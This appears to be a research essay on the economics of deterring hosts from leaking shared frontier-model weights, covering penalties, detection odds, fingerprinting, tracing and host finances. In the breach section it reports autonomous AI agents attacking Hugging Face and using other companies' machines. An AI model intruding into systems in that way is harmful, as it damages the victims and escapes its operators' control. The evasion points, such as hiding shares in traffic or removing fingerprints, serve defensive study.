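The penalty needed to deter a leak can depend heavily on how many rounds the leak exposes. Suppose each of T rounds is worth 1 to the group and there is no discounting. If the same key is used in every round, a leak in the first round exposes all of them, so the penalty must be at least T. With a permanent key, any fixed penalty is therefore too small once T is large enough. If each round has its own key, and nothing the group can leak opens another round, a penalty of 1 is enough. If a key lasts for w rounds, the necessary penalty is at most w times the value of the most valuable round.

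In Lin and colleagues' worked example, a round is worth $50,000 and the discount factor is 0.95 per round. The expected penalty must be at least $50,000 if a leak reaches one round, about $185,500 if it reaches four, and $1 million if it reaches all later rounds, as it does with a permanent key. A 40 percent chance of catching the group and fining it $500,000 gives an expected penalty of $200,000, which is enough for one round or four but only a fifth of what a permanent key requires.

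The $50,000 is invented. For real amounts, Lin and colleagues used an earlier study's data on 196,691 attacks on Ethereum users, in which the attacker's median profit was $24 and the largest was $20,084. If one key covers 32 batches, the penalty has to be about $770 if each batch is worth the median profit, and about $643,000 if each is worth the largest.

They also calculated how much each member should stand to lose. If members post stakes, the stakes in every group able to leak must add up to at least the value of that group's leak. With equal stakes, each must be at least the largest value of λₘ/m for group sizes m from k to n, where λₘ is what m members can earn together by leaking. For the three hosts in the running example, this gives $3 billion each. Unequal stakes add up to more. If one host posts only $2 billion, the other two must post $4 billion each, for a total of $10 billion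 instead of $9 billion.

The formula also implies that a larger group can be more dangerous than the smallest possible one. If a third host could raise the proceeds from $6 billion to more than $9 billion, perhaps by supplying the computing power to sell the stolen model's output, the group of three would set the requirement.

### Model generations as rounds

For shared weights, the natural counterpart of a round is a generation of the model. Suppose the developer releases one generation a year and splits each into its own shares, and two hosts could sell any one generation for $6 billion. By leaking, they would lose $18 billion of future income in an open-ended relationship. If the leak also gave the buyer later generations, it would be worth $16.3 billion for three generations in total, $20.6 billion for four and $60 billion for an endless series. The hosts' future income would therefore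 deter a leak of three generations but not a leak of four.

Creating new shares more often doesn't shorten the reach the way changing a blockchain key does. A new key protects transactions that users haven't yet sent, but new shares of the same weights don't affect a readable copy that a buyer already has. Only a new model gives the hosts something new to protect, so each round may last many months and be worth billions.

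The colluders can also sell the weights all at once, because two hosts that have rebuilt a model hold the whole file and need no further access. By contrast, *TEE-BFT* describes a group that secretly sees upcoming stock-market trades. That group would have to keep its access for a long time to capture much of the market's value, because only about 5 percent of the US market changes hands in a month.

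Hosts that have kept their old shares can also add earlier models to the sale, because those weights are still secret. A committee's transactions soon become public anyway, so the buyer pays only to see them early. Lin and colleagues point out the same problem with secret ballots, where a leaked key also decrypts votes from past elections. For data that never become public, their threshold is only a lower bound on the necessary penalty. A leaked model might also help the buyer build its own next model, which would make one generation worth more than its separate price.

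The assumption that a leak is public and final is harder to defend for weights, because a buyer could use a stolen model privately. If the two hosts keep their contracts, they will receive shares of the next generation and can sell that model too. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a group able to keep leaking after paying a single penalty would collect the value of every later round, however often the keys changed. In the example, that would mean $60 billion in sales against at most $18 billion in lost income.

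Lin and colleagues also model one group at a time and assume that everyone else is honest. In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two pairs of hosts share a member, so a host may worry that the other two will leak without it. Suppose each host believes there is a one-in-five chance every year that the other two will leak, and that the developer would then stop paying all three. Each would value its future income at $2.57 billion instead of $9 billion, and two of them would have only $5.14 billion to lose. The fear that others will leak could therefore lead two hosts to leak first. Lin and colleagues do not solve this race between groups.

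### When rebuilding the secret is the goal

Older research on rational secret sharing also studies selfish shareholders, but there they are supposed to rebuild the secret. Each wants to learn it and prefers that few others do. A shareholder who withholds its share while the rest reveal theirs may be the only one to learn the secret, so everyone withholds and nobody learns it. *Rational Secret Sharing with Repeated Games* (Maleka, Shareef and Pandu Rangan, 2008) was the first paper to apply repeated play to this problem.

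Nojoumian and Stinson's *Socio-Rational Secret Sharing as a New Direction in Rational Cryptography* describes the two punishments that Maleka and colleagues considered. In the first, nobody reveals a share again after the first refusal, which also hurts the innocent players. In the second, the players withhold their shares from the offender for a fixed number of games, so a player can cheat over a valuable secret and wait out the punishment while the secrets are worth little.

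Nojoumian and Stinson propose public reputations instead. The person distributing the shares favors players with good records, for example by inviting 50 percent from that group, 30 percent from newcomers and 20 percent from players with bad records. If future invitations are valuable enough, each player does better by revealing its share, whatever the others do. But *Repeated rational secret sharing, revisited* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2012) shows that cooperation is impossible when fully informed players know how many games remain.

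A developer can't use these results directly, because it wants the hosts to keep their shares apart. But fixed punishments have the same weakness here. In the running example, a four-year ban costs two hosts $6.19 billion, which is enough to deter them from leaking a model generation worth $6 billion. If the next generation is worth $8 billion, they would gain more from leaking it than they would lose from the ban.

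Colluding hosts, however, face the problem that this research tries to solve. If A sends its share to B first, B can rebuild the weights alone, sell them and keep the whole $6 billion. A therefore has reason to distrust B, which benefits the developer. Anything that helps the holders of a secret's shares cooperate to rebuild it could also help hosts leak the weights.

### Repetition can help the colluders too

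Tas and Boneh (2022) analysed this problem for bribery in *Cryptoeconomic Security for Data Availability Committees*. These committees store blockchain data and supply it on request. Each member, called a node, posts a stake that it can lose if it fails to answer. Any k of the N nodes can together answer a request, so a briber who wants requests to fail and already controls f nodes must win over N − f − k + 1 more. To be sure of success, the briber must pay each of these nodes its stake minus the small cost of answering. The total bribe must therefore cover their combined loss, just as G must for a group of hosts.

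In the paper's numerical example, the briber needs 100,000 nodes, each with a stake of 32 ether (Ethereum's currency). Making one request certain to fail would cost the briber about $3.9 billion at July 2022 prices, and giving it a 0.1 percent chance of failing would cost about $3.9 million.

A node might take the bribe and answer anyway, or the briber might refuse to pay afterwards. A trusted intermediary could prevent this, but Tas and Boneh prove in their Theorem 9 that repeated dealings can replace it. Before each request, the briber makes its offer and a shared random coin decides whether the bribed nodes should withhold their answers. A node that answers when it should have stayed silent gets no more bribes, and the nodes stop cooperating if the briber offers too little. If everyone values the future enough, this grim trigger sustains the bribery, and requests fail as often as they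 would if both sides could make binding promises.

A higher discount factor can therefore hurt a developer as well as help it. It makes the hosts' future income more valuable to them, but it also makes it easier for the hosts and their buyer to trust each other when arranging a leak. That trust depends on repeated dealings. A public leak that ends the hosts' contracts leaves them no further models to sell, so they would have to rely on other business with each other or on a buyer they expect to deal with again. If the leak stays secret, they can sell each new generation of models and stop as soon as anyone cheats.

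The amounts can be close enough that such trust decides whether the hosts leak. With three payments left, two hosts in the running example would lose $4.88 billion by leaking. If they see a one-in-five chance that the buyer won't pay, their expected proceeds fall from $6 billion to $4.8 billion, and leaking is no longer worth it. Most of that doubt goes away if the buyer has paid them before and wants to buy the next model too.

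## Whether a leak is noticed and traced to the hosts

Two hosts that sell the weights in secret may keep their contracts for years, or for good. They lose their future income only if the developer discovers the leak and works out who was responsible. Let p be the chance that this happens and L the number of years it takes. A host in an open-ended relationship then risks only p·δᴸ·V by leaking, so it stays honest if

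g ≤ p·δᴸ·V.

If a host in the running example has an even chance of being caught after two years, its expected loss from leaking is 0.5 × 0.81 × $9 billion, or $3.65 billion, which is still more than the $3 billion it would get from the leak. If only five payments are left, the host collects two before anyone acts and can lose only the last three. Those three are worth $1.98 billion today, so the expected loss is $0.99 billion, which is less than the $3 billion gain, and the condition fails.

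| Years until the developer acts | Most a host can lose, no planned end | Chance of being caught needed | Most a host can lose, five payments left | Chance of being caught needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9.00 billion | 33% | $3.69 billion | 81% |
| 1 | $8.10 billion | 37% | $2.79 billion | Certainty is not enough |
| 2 | $7.29 billion | 41% | $1.98 billion | Certainty is not enough |
| 5 | $5.31 billion | 56% | Nothing | Certainty is not enough |
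| 10 | $3.14 billion | 96% | Nothing | Certainty is not enough |

The table covers the case where the developer identifies both colluders. If it can name only one, the pair risks $3.65 billion for a $6 billion leak, and the two can divide the money so that both expect to gain. To deter them, the developer would need at least an 82 percent chance of naming one host within two years.

Lin and colleagues treat only tracing as uncertain. With weights, noticing the leak is also uncertain, so p is the chance of noticing a leak multiplied by the chance of tracing it once noticed. A developer that notices 80 percent of leaks and traces 60 percent of those has a p of 48 percent. Deterrence depends on the hosts' estimate of p, which may be higher or lower than the true value.

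### Publication, sale and private use

If the hosts publish the weights, the developer will probably know within days, though it may not know who leaked them. A sale to one buyer is harder to notice. It might be discovered if the buyer offers the model to the public or an employee on either side talks, but a careful buyer could use the model undetected for years. Private use by a host is the hardest to notice, since no outsider needs access to the model.

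The hosts choose which kind of leak to commit, so the developer has to deter each kind separately. Suppose private use of the weights is worth $1 billion to a host, and the chance of being caught after two years is 5 percent. The host's expected loss is then $0.36 billion, so it gains on average by leaking. The same contract would deter it from a $3 billion sale with a 50 percent chance of being caught. To deter private use, the developer would need about a 14 percent chance of catching it.

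Secrecy does limit what the hosts can earn, because sales large enough to bring a host $3 billion would be hard to hide.

### How known leaks came to light

In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the weights. The leak was obvious at once, but many people had received identical files, and Meta did not publicly name the source.

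In January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French developer Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. He said Mistral had watermarked the copy, meaning it had hidden a mark in it, but he did not say whether the mark had led Mistral to the customer.

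Both leaks became known because somebody published the weights. A successful private sale would leave no such public record, so a developer can't use these cases to estimate how likely it is to notice one.

A more recent case shows how long even a cooperative host can take to find out what it has lost. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, discovered on October 6, 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first notice, three days later, Fireworks reported no sign that model data had leaked, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). A month later it confirmed that the intruders had reached "incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks wanted an answer and had hired outside investigators, but a disloyal host would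 not help in this way.

It can also be hard to tell when stolen material was taken. In September 2026 someone offered Mistral's code for sale, though not its weights. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reports that Mistral denied a new breach and that the code looked much like material from a leak in May. A developer that had changed hosts between May and September would not know whether to suspect the old hosts or the new ones.

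### Recognising a stolen copy

A developer that suspects a model was copied from its own can check for a fingerprint, a feature that distinguishes the developer's model and its descendants from others. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) divides fingerprinting methods by the access they need. An investigator who has the full file can compare the weights, while one who can only reach the model through an online service has to send prompts and compare the answers. An investigator can do neither if a host only uses the stolen model internally.

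Some fingerprints are natural features of the model, and others are added on purpose. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) tested added fingerprints against two common ways of altering a copy. They survived quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. Most of the tested models also kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning, or further training, on general instructions and medical conversations. A determined thief could also merge the model with others or distill it, which means training a new model to imitate it. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists both among the changes that can weaken fingerprints.

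A fingerprint test can also flag an unrelated model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) measures both kinds of error on altered copies of five open models with 135 million to 8 billion weights. The true positive rate is the fraction of real descendants that the test detects, and the false positive rate is the fraction of unrelated models that it wrongly flags. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a developer who checked 1,000 unrelated models would get about ten false alarms.

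Even a perfect fingerprint shows only where the model came from, not who leaked it. Under ordinary hosting, the developer could put a different mark in each host's copy. In a standard 2-of-3 scheme, every pair of hosts rebuilds the same weights, so the mark would be the same whichever pair leaked them.

The developer could make a separately marked version of the model for each pair of hosts and split it between the two, so that a leaked copy would point to the pair that rebuilt it. Each of the three hosts would then have to store two shares instead of one. A 3-of-5 scheme would require ten versions, and each host would store six shares. If all three hosts in the example colluded, they could compare the versions and try to remove the marks.

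### Tracing the shares

Cryptographers have also looked for ways to trace a leak to particular shares. Traceable secret sharing is meant to do this when fewer than k hosts leak. Suppose host A wants to sell its share to a buyer who hopes to get a second one elsewhere. Host A might hide its share in a program that outputs the secret once the buyer adds another share. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, call this program a reconstruction box. An investigator who obtains the box feeds it other shares and uses its responses to work out whose share is inside.

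Goyal and colleagues found that it is easy to build boxes that defeat the tracing in all previous schemes, and they designed stronger schemes. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for boxes that remember earlier queries. In *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024), the shares are twice the size of the secret, so the extra storage is trivial for a password but not for a frontier model.

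This kind of tracing could make it risky for one host to seek a buyer alone, but it doesn't cover a leak by k hosts. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (Qiao, Long and colleagues, 2026) excludes such groups from its quantum version because they can rebuild the secret themselves without leaving "a meaningful tracing target".

Threshold traitor tracing covers groups of k or more, but the secret they share is a key for decrypting messages rather than model weights. *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, describes how an investigator can respond if k of the parties sell a decryption program. The investigator sends the program specially malformed messages and identifies at least one seller from its responses. This assumes that a whistleblower hands over the program and that the program keeps no record of earlier messages.

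The sellers could avoid the test by keeping the program, decrypting messages for the buyer on request, and shutting down the service if they received a suspicious message. Boneh and colleagues think buyers may reject this arrangement because the sellers would see the decrypted data first and could exploit it. This is a smaller worry for someone buying weights, because the model remains useful even if the hosts also have it.

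Neither kind of tracing works if the hosts hand over only the rebuilt weights, because the investigator needs a program that accepts shares or decrypts messages, and a weights file does neither. Even for decryption programs, many schemes identify only one colluder. *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Zhandry, 2026) shows that, with existing techniques, identifying nearly all the colluders requires encrypted messages whose size grows with the threshold.

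Finding shares in a buyer's possession would not prove who leaked them either. In common schemes, any k holders can calculate everyone else's share. In the earlier example with the secret number 37, hosts 1 and 2 can extend their line by one step to find host 3's share. They can then sell that share and let host 3 take the blame.

### Paying a colluder to inform

The colluders know who took part, so the developer could try to get them to inform on each other. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which, whenever enough shareholders collude to rebuild the secret, at least one of them can obtain evidence against another. No one can fabricate this evidence against an honest shareholder, even with help from the person who distributed the shares. Signing every share would not be enough, because the colluders could remove the signatures before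 exchanging the shares.

The scheme forces anyone who rebuilds the secret to perform an enormous number of calculations. These are easy on one computer but assumed to be too slow under multi-party computation, in which several computers work together while keeping their data hidden from each other. The colluders therefore can't use multi-party computation to extract the secret without exposing themselves. The developer could not simply store the weights this way, because shared custody depends on the hosts using multi-party computation for every user request.

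*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, by Gong, Kate and colleagues, makes no assumption about how the parties collude. In its simpler mechanism, the first party to prove that it knows something about the secret gets a reward, and all the others pay a penalty. A host that expects its partner to report first will refuse to collude. In a 2-of-3 scheme, this works only if all three hosts respond to financial incentives, and when one colluder reports, the innocent third host also pays. The reward must also be smaller than the partner's penalty, or two hosts could stage a leak and share the difference.

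Their second mechanism protects the innocent by restricting which groups can rebuild the secret. In one example with seven parties, only seven groups of three can rebuild it, and any two parties belong to exactly one of these groups. If two members of a group inform, they identify the third. However, three absent parties can be enough to stop the service, compared with five in an ordinary 3-of-7 scheme.

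None of this helps if one company secretly controls k hosts. As Dziembowski and colleagues point out, such a company can rebuild the secret without colluding with anyone, so there is nobody to inform on it.

### What a storage audit can prove

A developer can check that a host still has its share. In *Rationally Analyzing Shelby*, Crystal, Goren and Kominers describe how a commercial storage network does this. Each provider publishes a short code calculated from all its data. The network then picks pieces of about one megabyte at random, and for each piece the provider has to send a proof of about one kilobyte that it matches the code. A provider that has thrown away much of its data will soon fail a check.

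A host gives the same audit answers whether or not it has copied its share, so no number of successful audits can show that it never gave the share away.

Network monitoring might detect a host transferring its share, because a share is at least as large as the model. But the host controls much of the equipment where the transfer would show up. The hosts also exchange large amounts of random-looking data whenever they run the model, and they could hide a share in that data.

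Asking the hosts to watch each other would not solve this. In Crystal and colleagues' model, if nobody checks the auditors, every provider skips both storage and auditing and reports that every audit passed. Occasional independent checks restore honest auditing because they can expose false reports about storage, but no comparable check exists for a report that nobody has made a copy.

### A hacked host looks like a disloyal one

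If the developer traces a leak to a particular host's share, the host may have sold the share, or someone may have stolen it. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes what happened to Uber, one of the customers affected by the Fireworks breaches. Uber says that an intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, and that no alert went off. A system that checks only credentials could not have distinguished the intruder from Fireworks.

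A leak may also be a supplier's fault. In the second breach, intruders attacked an outside cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks linked the first breach to a criminal group but did not say who was behind the second.

Hosts can't assume such break-ins are rare. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports tests of 25 specialist AI cloud companies between April and July 2026. In some cases, one customer could read another's data, often because of known software flaws or simple configuration mistakes. In the running example, stealing the weights from the hosts would take two shares, but two hosts that use the same supplier or the same faulty software could lose theirs together. A disloyal host could also leave a security flaw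 unfixed on purpose and later report a break-in.

Noticing a break-in can be much easier than finding the culprit. According to Nanos and colleagues, AI agents began attacking Hugging Face on July 9, 2026, and the company detected them four days later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system without identifying its owner. OpenAI came forward as the owner after its own investigation. The agents had also used machines at the hosting company Modal, through an access point that one of Modal's customers had left open. Modal told Fortune (2026) that its platform was not compromised. An investigator who traced the attack only to Modal would have blamed the wrong company.

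The developer could drop any host whose share gets out, without having to determine whether the host leaked it or someone stole it. Hosts would then have more reason to invest in security, but a careful host could still lose its contract because of a theft. The contract's terms determine whether the developer can end it early without proving a breach, but the developer can always decline to renew.

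### Punishing on uncertain evidence

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a similar problem among firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much its rivals produce. A low price may mean that a rival has cheated, or only that demand was weak. In their model, the firms start a price war of fixed length whenever the price falls below a certain level. No firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but have to fight the price wars anyway, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished.

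A developer that acts on uncertain evidence will sometimes drop an honest host. This weakens the deterrent, because a host that might lose its contract anyway has less to gain from honesty, much as if it had a lower discount factor. Suppose that acting on weaker evidence raises p from 0.5 to 0.7 but gives an honest host a 5% chance each year of losing its contract by mistake. V then falls from $9 billion to $6.21 billion. With a two-year delay, a leaker's expected loss falls from $3.65 billion to $3.18 billion, even though the developer catches more leakers.

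If the developer can't tell which pair of hosts leaked the weights, it could drop all three. It would then only have to notice the leak, not trace it. But the innocent host would lose $9 billion of future profit, and each host would value its own future income less for fear that the other two might leak.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that partners can sometimes cooperate better if they receive information about each other later and in larger batches. They can then judge many signals together and punish only when the combined evidence is strong, so they punish by mistake less often.

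For example, suppose the developer tests each host every three months. The test wrongly flags an honest host 5 percent of the time and correctly flags a leaker 60 percent of the time. The developer could drop a host at the end of the year after a single flag, or it could require two flags out of four:

| Rule | Honest hosts dropped per year | Leakers caught in the first year | V for an honest host | What a leaker stands to lose |
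|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 18.5% | 97% | $3.37 billion | $2.39 billion |
| Two flags | 1.4% | 82% | $7.99 billion | $5.80 billion |

The last column allows for the chance that an honest host would have lost its contract too. Only the stricter rule deters a $3 billion leak, although it catches fewer leakers. The developer needs results from at least two tests to apply the stricter rule, but could act after the first test under the looser one. The calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If the same harmless quirk in a host's system sets off every test, running more tests adds little information.

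While the developer waits, it can withhold shares of its next model from a suspected host, which limits the damage without ending the relationship. Waiting is much less useful when the contract has a known end. If five payments remain and the developer waits a year, a leaker can lose at most $2.79 billion, even if the evidence is perfect by then.

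## Which discount rate a host applies

So far, every host in the running example has had a discount factor of 0.9, which is a discount rate of 11.1 percent a year. Real hosts may apply a higher or lower rate, for two reasons. Their owners want a return on their money, so they prefer a dollar now to a dollar in a year. They also know the dollar may never arrive, because the host might go bankrupt, the developer might fail or a government might end the arrangement.

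Let r be the yearly return the owners require, and h the chance in any year that the hosting business ends for reasons unrelated to a leak. A payment due in a year arrives with probability 1 − h, and the owners divide it by 1 + r because they have to wait for it. So

δ = (1 − h)/(1 + r),

and in an open-ended relationship

V = (1 − h)π/(r + h).

If the owners require 10 percent, a host in the example has the following V to set against its $3 billion from a leak:

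| Yearly chance that the business ends (h) | V, no planned end | V, five payments left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10.00 billion | $3.79 billion |
| 5% | $6.33 billion | $3.29 billion |
| 10% | $4.50 billion | $2.85 billion |
| 15% | $3.40 billion | $2.46 billion |
| 20% | $2.67 billion | $2.12 billion |

In an open-ended relationship, the host stays honest at h = 15 percent but not at 20 percent, and the dividing line is 17.5 percent. With five payments left, the line is at about 8 percent. The chance that the developer drops an honest host by mistake counts towards h as well. (The earlier example of such mistakes let the host collect one last payment. This formula doesn't, so it gives slightly lower values.)

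The two parts combine into a single yearly discount rate, (r + h)/(1 − h). For a $3 billion leak payoff, these are the highest rates at which a host still stays honest:

| Payments still to come | Break-even discount rate |
|---|---|
| No planned end | 33% |
| Ten | 31% |
| Five | 20% |
| Four | 13% |
| Three | 0% |

With three payments left, even a perfectly patient host only breaks even, since the payments add up to exactly $3 billion.

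### Large companies

Staying honest is like an investment, because the host gives up $3 billion now in return for $1 billion a year. To judge investments, large companies usually estimate their cost of capital, which is the return their lenders and shareholders expect. They then set a hurdle rate, the return a new project has to beat.

Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, collected about 7,000 observations of cost of capital and hurdle rates from conference calls that 3,000 companies in 20 countries held with analysts. When they sorted companies by estimated cost of capital, the typical cost of capital ranged from 7 percent in the lowest group to a little over 10 percent in the highest. Hurdle rates were on average 3 percentage points above the cost of capital, and in the United States the gap grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020.

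These figures describe large listed companies, so they are only a stand-in for figures from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They suggest a cost of capital of 7 to 10 percent and a hurdle rate of perhaps 10 to 15 percent. Ignoring h, a host in an open-ended relationship would have a V of $14.3 billion at 7 percent and $6.7 billion at 15 percent. It would pass the test easily at either rate, and would still pass at both with five payments left. With four left, the choice of rate matters, because the host would stay honest if it applied its cost of capital but not if it applied a 15 percent hurdle rate.

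The cost of capital is probably closer to the right rate for custody. Gormsen and Huber found larger gaps between the discount rate and the cost of capital at companies with financial or organisational constraints, and keeping a share secret takes hardly any money or management time. But they also found larger gaps at companies that face little competition, and the biggest cloud companies may be among them.

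Hurdle rates also change slowly. Most companies in the data revised theirs less than once every five years, and a change in the cost of capital had almost no effect on hurdle rates within two years. A developer that signs a five-year contract with a large host can therefore expect r to stay about the same, although h may change.

Even a very safe host loses its hosting income if the developer fails. One supplier's terms roughly indicate the price of that risk. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic, a frontier developer, pay the chip company Broadcom for rented equipment in promissory notes instead of cash. The notes earn 9 percent a year, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. The 9 percent rate should already allow for the chance that Anthropic never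 pays. At 9 percent, V would be $11.1 billion. However, Anthropic blacked out many prices in the published contracts, so Broadcom may be getting something else in return for waiting.

### Smaller hosts

The best figures on what specialist AI hosting companies pay to borrow come from CoreWeave, because investors trade its debt every day. CoreWeave rents chips to Meta and others. In early December 2026 it completed a $4.35 billion loan, secured by the chips that serve Meta, at 3 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, or about 7 percent, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). About a week earlier, one of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds was yielding 18 percent, according to Ehsan's *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (2026).

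Neither the 7 percent nor the 18 percent is CoreWeave's r. Lenders accept 7 percent because they are relying on Meta and the chips for repayment. The bond yields 18 percent only if CoreWeave never defaults, so much of that yield compensates investors for default risk. Adding a separate h to the 18 percent would count that risk twice.

A better way to estimate h is from the price of insurance against default. Ehsan cites figures for CoreWeave that imply a 68 percent chance of default within five years, or about 20 percent a year. With r at 10 percent, V is then $2.6 billion, too little to deter the $3 billion leak. But insurance prices exaggerate the risk, because sellers charge extra for bearing it. The usual correction is to combine such odds with a nearly riskless interest rate. At 4 percent, V is $3.3 billion, which would narrowly deter a host with CoreWeave's default odds in an open-ended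 relationship. With five payments left, V would be too small at either rate.

These rates move quickly, unlike large companies' hurdle rates. Applied Digital, which was building a data centre for CoreWeave, borrowed at 10 percent in November 2025 and at 7 percent in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). CoreWeave's own borrowing costs then rose. Bonds it sold that June at 9.675 percent were yielding about 15 percent by mid-October (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*). A developer that checked a host's finances only when signing the contract could be relying on badly outdated information within six months.

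CoreWeave is also unusually indebted. Its interest expense equaled 24 percent of its revenue in 2025, and its debt grew by almost two-thirds in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *CoreWeave，撕开了AI算力债务狂欢的第一道裂缝* (2026). Other small hosts may be much safer. Nebius, a rival, pays an interest rate 3 percentage points lower than CoreWeave's on the loans compared in Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Pays SOFR +5.5%. Nebius Pays +2.5%*.

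### When creditors bear the loss

Suppose a host has an 80 percent chance of failing within a year. With r at 10 percent, its δ is 0.18 and its V is only $220 million, so even a leak that paid $250 million would tempt it. The host's owners would get the leak money while they still own the company, but its creditors will probably own it by the time the lost hosting income would have arrived.

Debt can weaken a host's incentives even if its business is sound. Shareholders receive only what is left after the company has paid its lenders, and they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Say the host's future hosting profit is worth $9 billion, and it has debts that its other assets don't cover. If it leaks and gets away with it, the company is worth $12 billion before those debts. If the developer catches it at once, the company is worth only the $3 billion from the leak. The more it owes,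 the more likely the developer must be to catch it:

| Debts not covered by other assets | Chance of being caught needed to deter a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| $4 billion | 38% |
| $6 billion | 50% |
| $8 billion | 75% |
| $9 billion | 100% |

If the host has $8 billion of debt, its shareholders keep $1 billion if it doesn't leak, $4 billion if it leaks undetected, and nothing if the leak is detected. They therefore gain from leaking unless the chance of detection is at least three in four. Lenders bear most of the loss from a detected leak. The table assumes that the $3 billion from the leak stays in the company. If the shareholders could pay it out to themselves before detection, even certain detection would not deter a host that owed more than $6 billion.

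A host's lenders have good reason to prevent a leak, since the hosting income repays their loans. They can demand inspections or a say in large decisions, but they are no better able than the developer to notice someone copying a share.

A desperate host still needs a second host to leak the weights. If a host with nothing to lose approaches a healthy one with a V of $9 billion, the pair would lose $9 billion by leaking and gain only $6 billion. Two desperate hosts would gain the same $6 billion and lose nothing. The threshold therefore protects the weights better when the hosts' financial troubles are unrelated, because two are then less likely to be desperate at once.

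In AI hosting, they may well be related. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing of AI investment "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. It also noted repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies have more than $4 trillion in debts and other commitments, which could come under strain if expectations for AI revenue fell.

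One company's financial troubles can affect others. In September 2026, for example, the owners of a data centre in Virginia issued a bond at 9.25 percent interest, about 2.7 points more than borrowers with similar credit ratings paid. 赵 reports in *AI算力融资正被重新定价* that the rating agency S&P named the site's dependence on one financially weak tenant, CoreWeave, as a key risk. A fall in AI revenue could hurt the developer, its hosts and their landlords in the same month. The Bank's warning covers the whole financial system, so it doesn't give a value of h for any host, but it does suggest that a developer shouldn't treat its hosts' chances of failure as independent.

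### The people who decide

A company's managers may be less patient than its owners. Suppose the executive who decides whether to leak expects to leave after three more payments and cares only about the profit made before then. At a discount factor of 0.9, those payments are worth $2.44 billion, less than the leak would bring in, even if the hosting relationship has no planned end. A 20 percent chance each year that the executive leaves has the same effect on δ as a 20 percent chance each year that the business ends.

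Paying the executive in shares they must keep for years after leaving would lengthen that horizon, provided the share price would fall when a leak became known. A bonus tied to yearly profit shortens it, but rewards a leak only if the company can pass off the proceeds as ordinary income. The executive also risks prison, while most of the money goes to the company. If the executive can't take a large part of the proceeds, these personal risks may well outweigh any impatience about hosting profit.

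### If the host expects very rapid AI progress

Rapid AI progress could make hosts value future hosting income less. The Bank of England thinks that demand for capital to build AI may already be pushing up real (after-inflation) interest rates worldwide. People who expect to be much richer soon also have less reason to save, so they want a higher return for waiting. This effect is modest at first, since raising r from 10 to 12 percent lowers V from $10 billion to $8.3 billion. The effect through h would be larger if the host thinks that within a few years the developer may lose its lead, governments may take over the data centres, or some other upheaval may end the contract.

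On the other hand, hosting could become much more profitable. If π grows by a fraction γ each year after the next payment, then in an open-ended relationship

V = δπ/(1 − δ(1 + γ)),

as long as δ(1 + γ) is below 1. With r at 10 percent and h at 20 percent, growth of 10 percent a year raises V from $2.67 billion to $3.64 billion, enough to keep the host honest. But most of that gain comes from distant payments. With five payments left, the same growth raises V only from $2.12 billion to $2.44 billion. For contracts of ordinary length, a host that expects upheaval is therefore likely to value its future income less, unless it expects profits to rise very steeply or very soon.

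### Experiments with a random end

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people respond to the chance of future dealings, though they can't watch hosts decide whether to leak. After each round of a game, a computer randomly selects whether there will be another. If the chance of another round is 75 percent, δ is 0.75. A session takes about an hour, so r is practically zero and the experiments test only how people respond to h.

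In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University undergraduates play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money in 18 sessions. Each student played between 23 and 77 games, with a new randomly chosen partner each time. A player who defected against a cooperating partner got 50 points and left the partner with 12. Each player got 25 points if both defected, and 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session, if both cooperated.

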